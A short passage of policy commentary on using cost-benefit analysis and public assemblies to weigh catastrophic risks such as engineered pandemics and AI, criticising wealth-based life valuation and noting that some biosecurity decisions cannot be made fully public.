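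Cost-benefit analysis already reflects a kind of public judgement, since agencies estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. But the method gives more weight to richer people, because they can pay more for safety. Applied country by country, it would value a Nigerian's life at a small fraction of an American's, even though the same engineered virus could kill them both. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only American deaths.

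Some decisions cannot be fully public. An assembly choosing between defences against engineered disease might need to know which attacks would be easiest, and publishing that would help an attacker. Without seeing instructions for making a virus, it could still decide how much to spend on disease compared with AI, and how large a risk would justify closing a laboratory.
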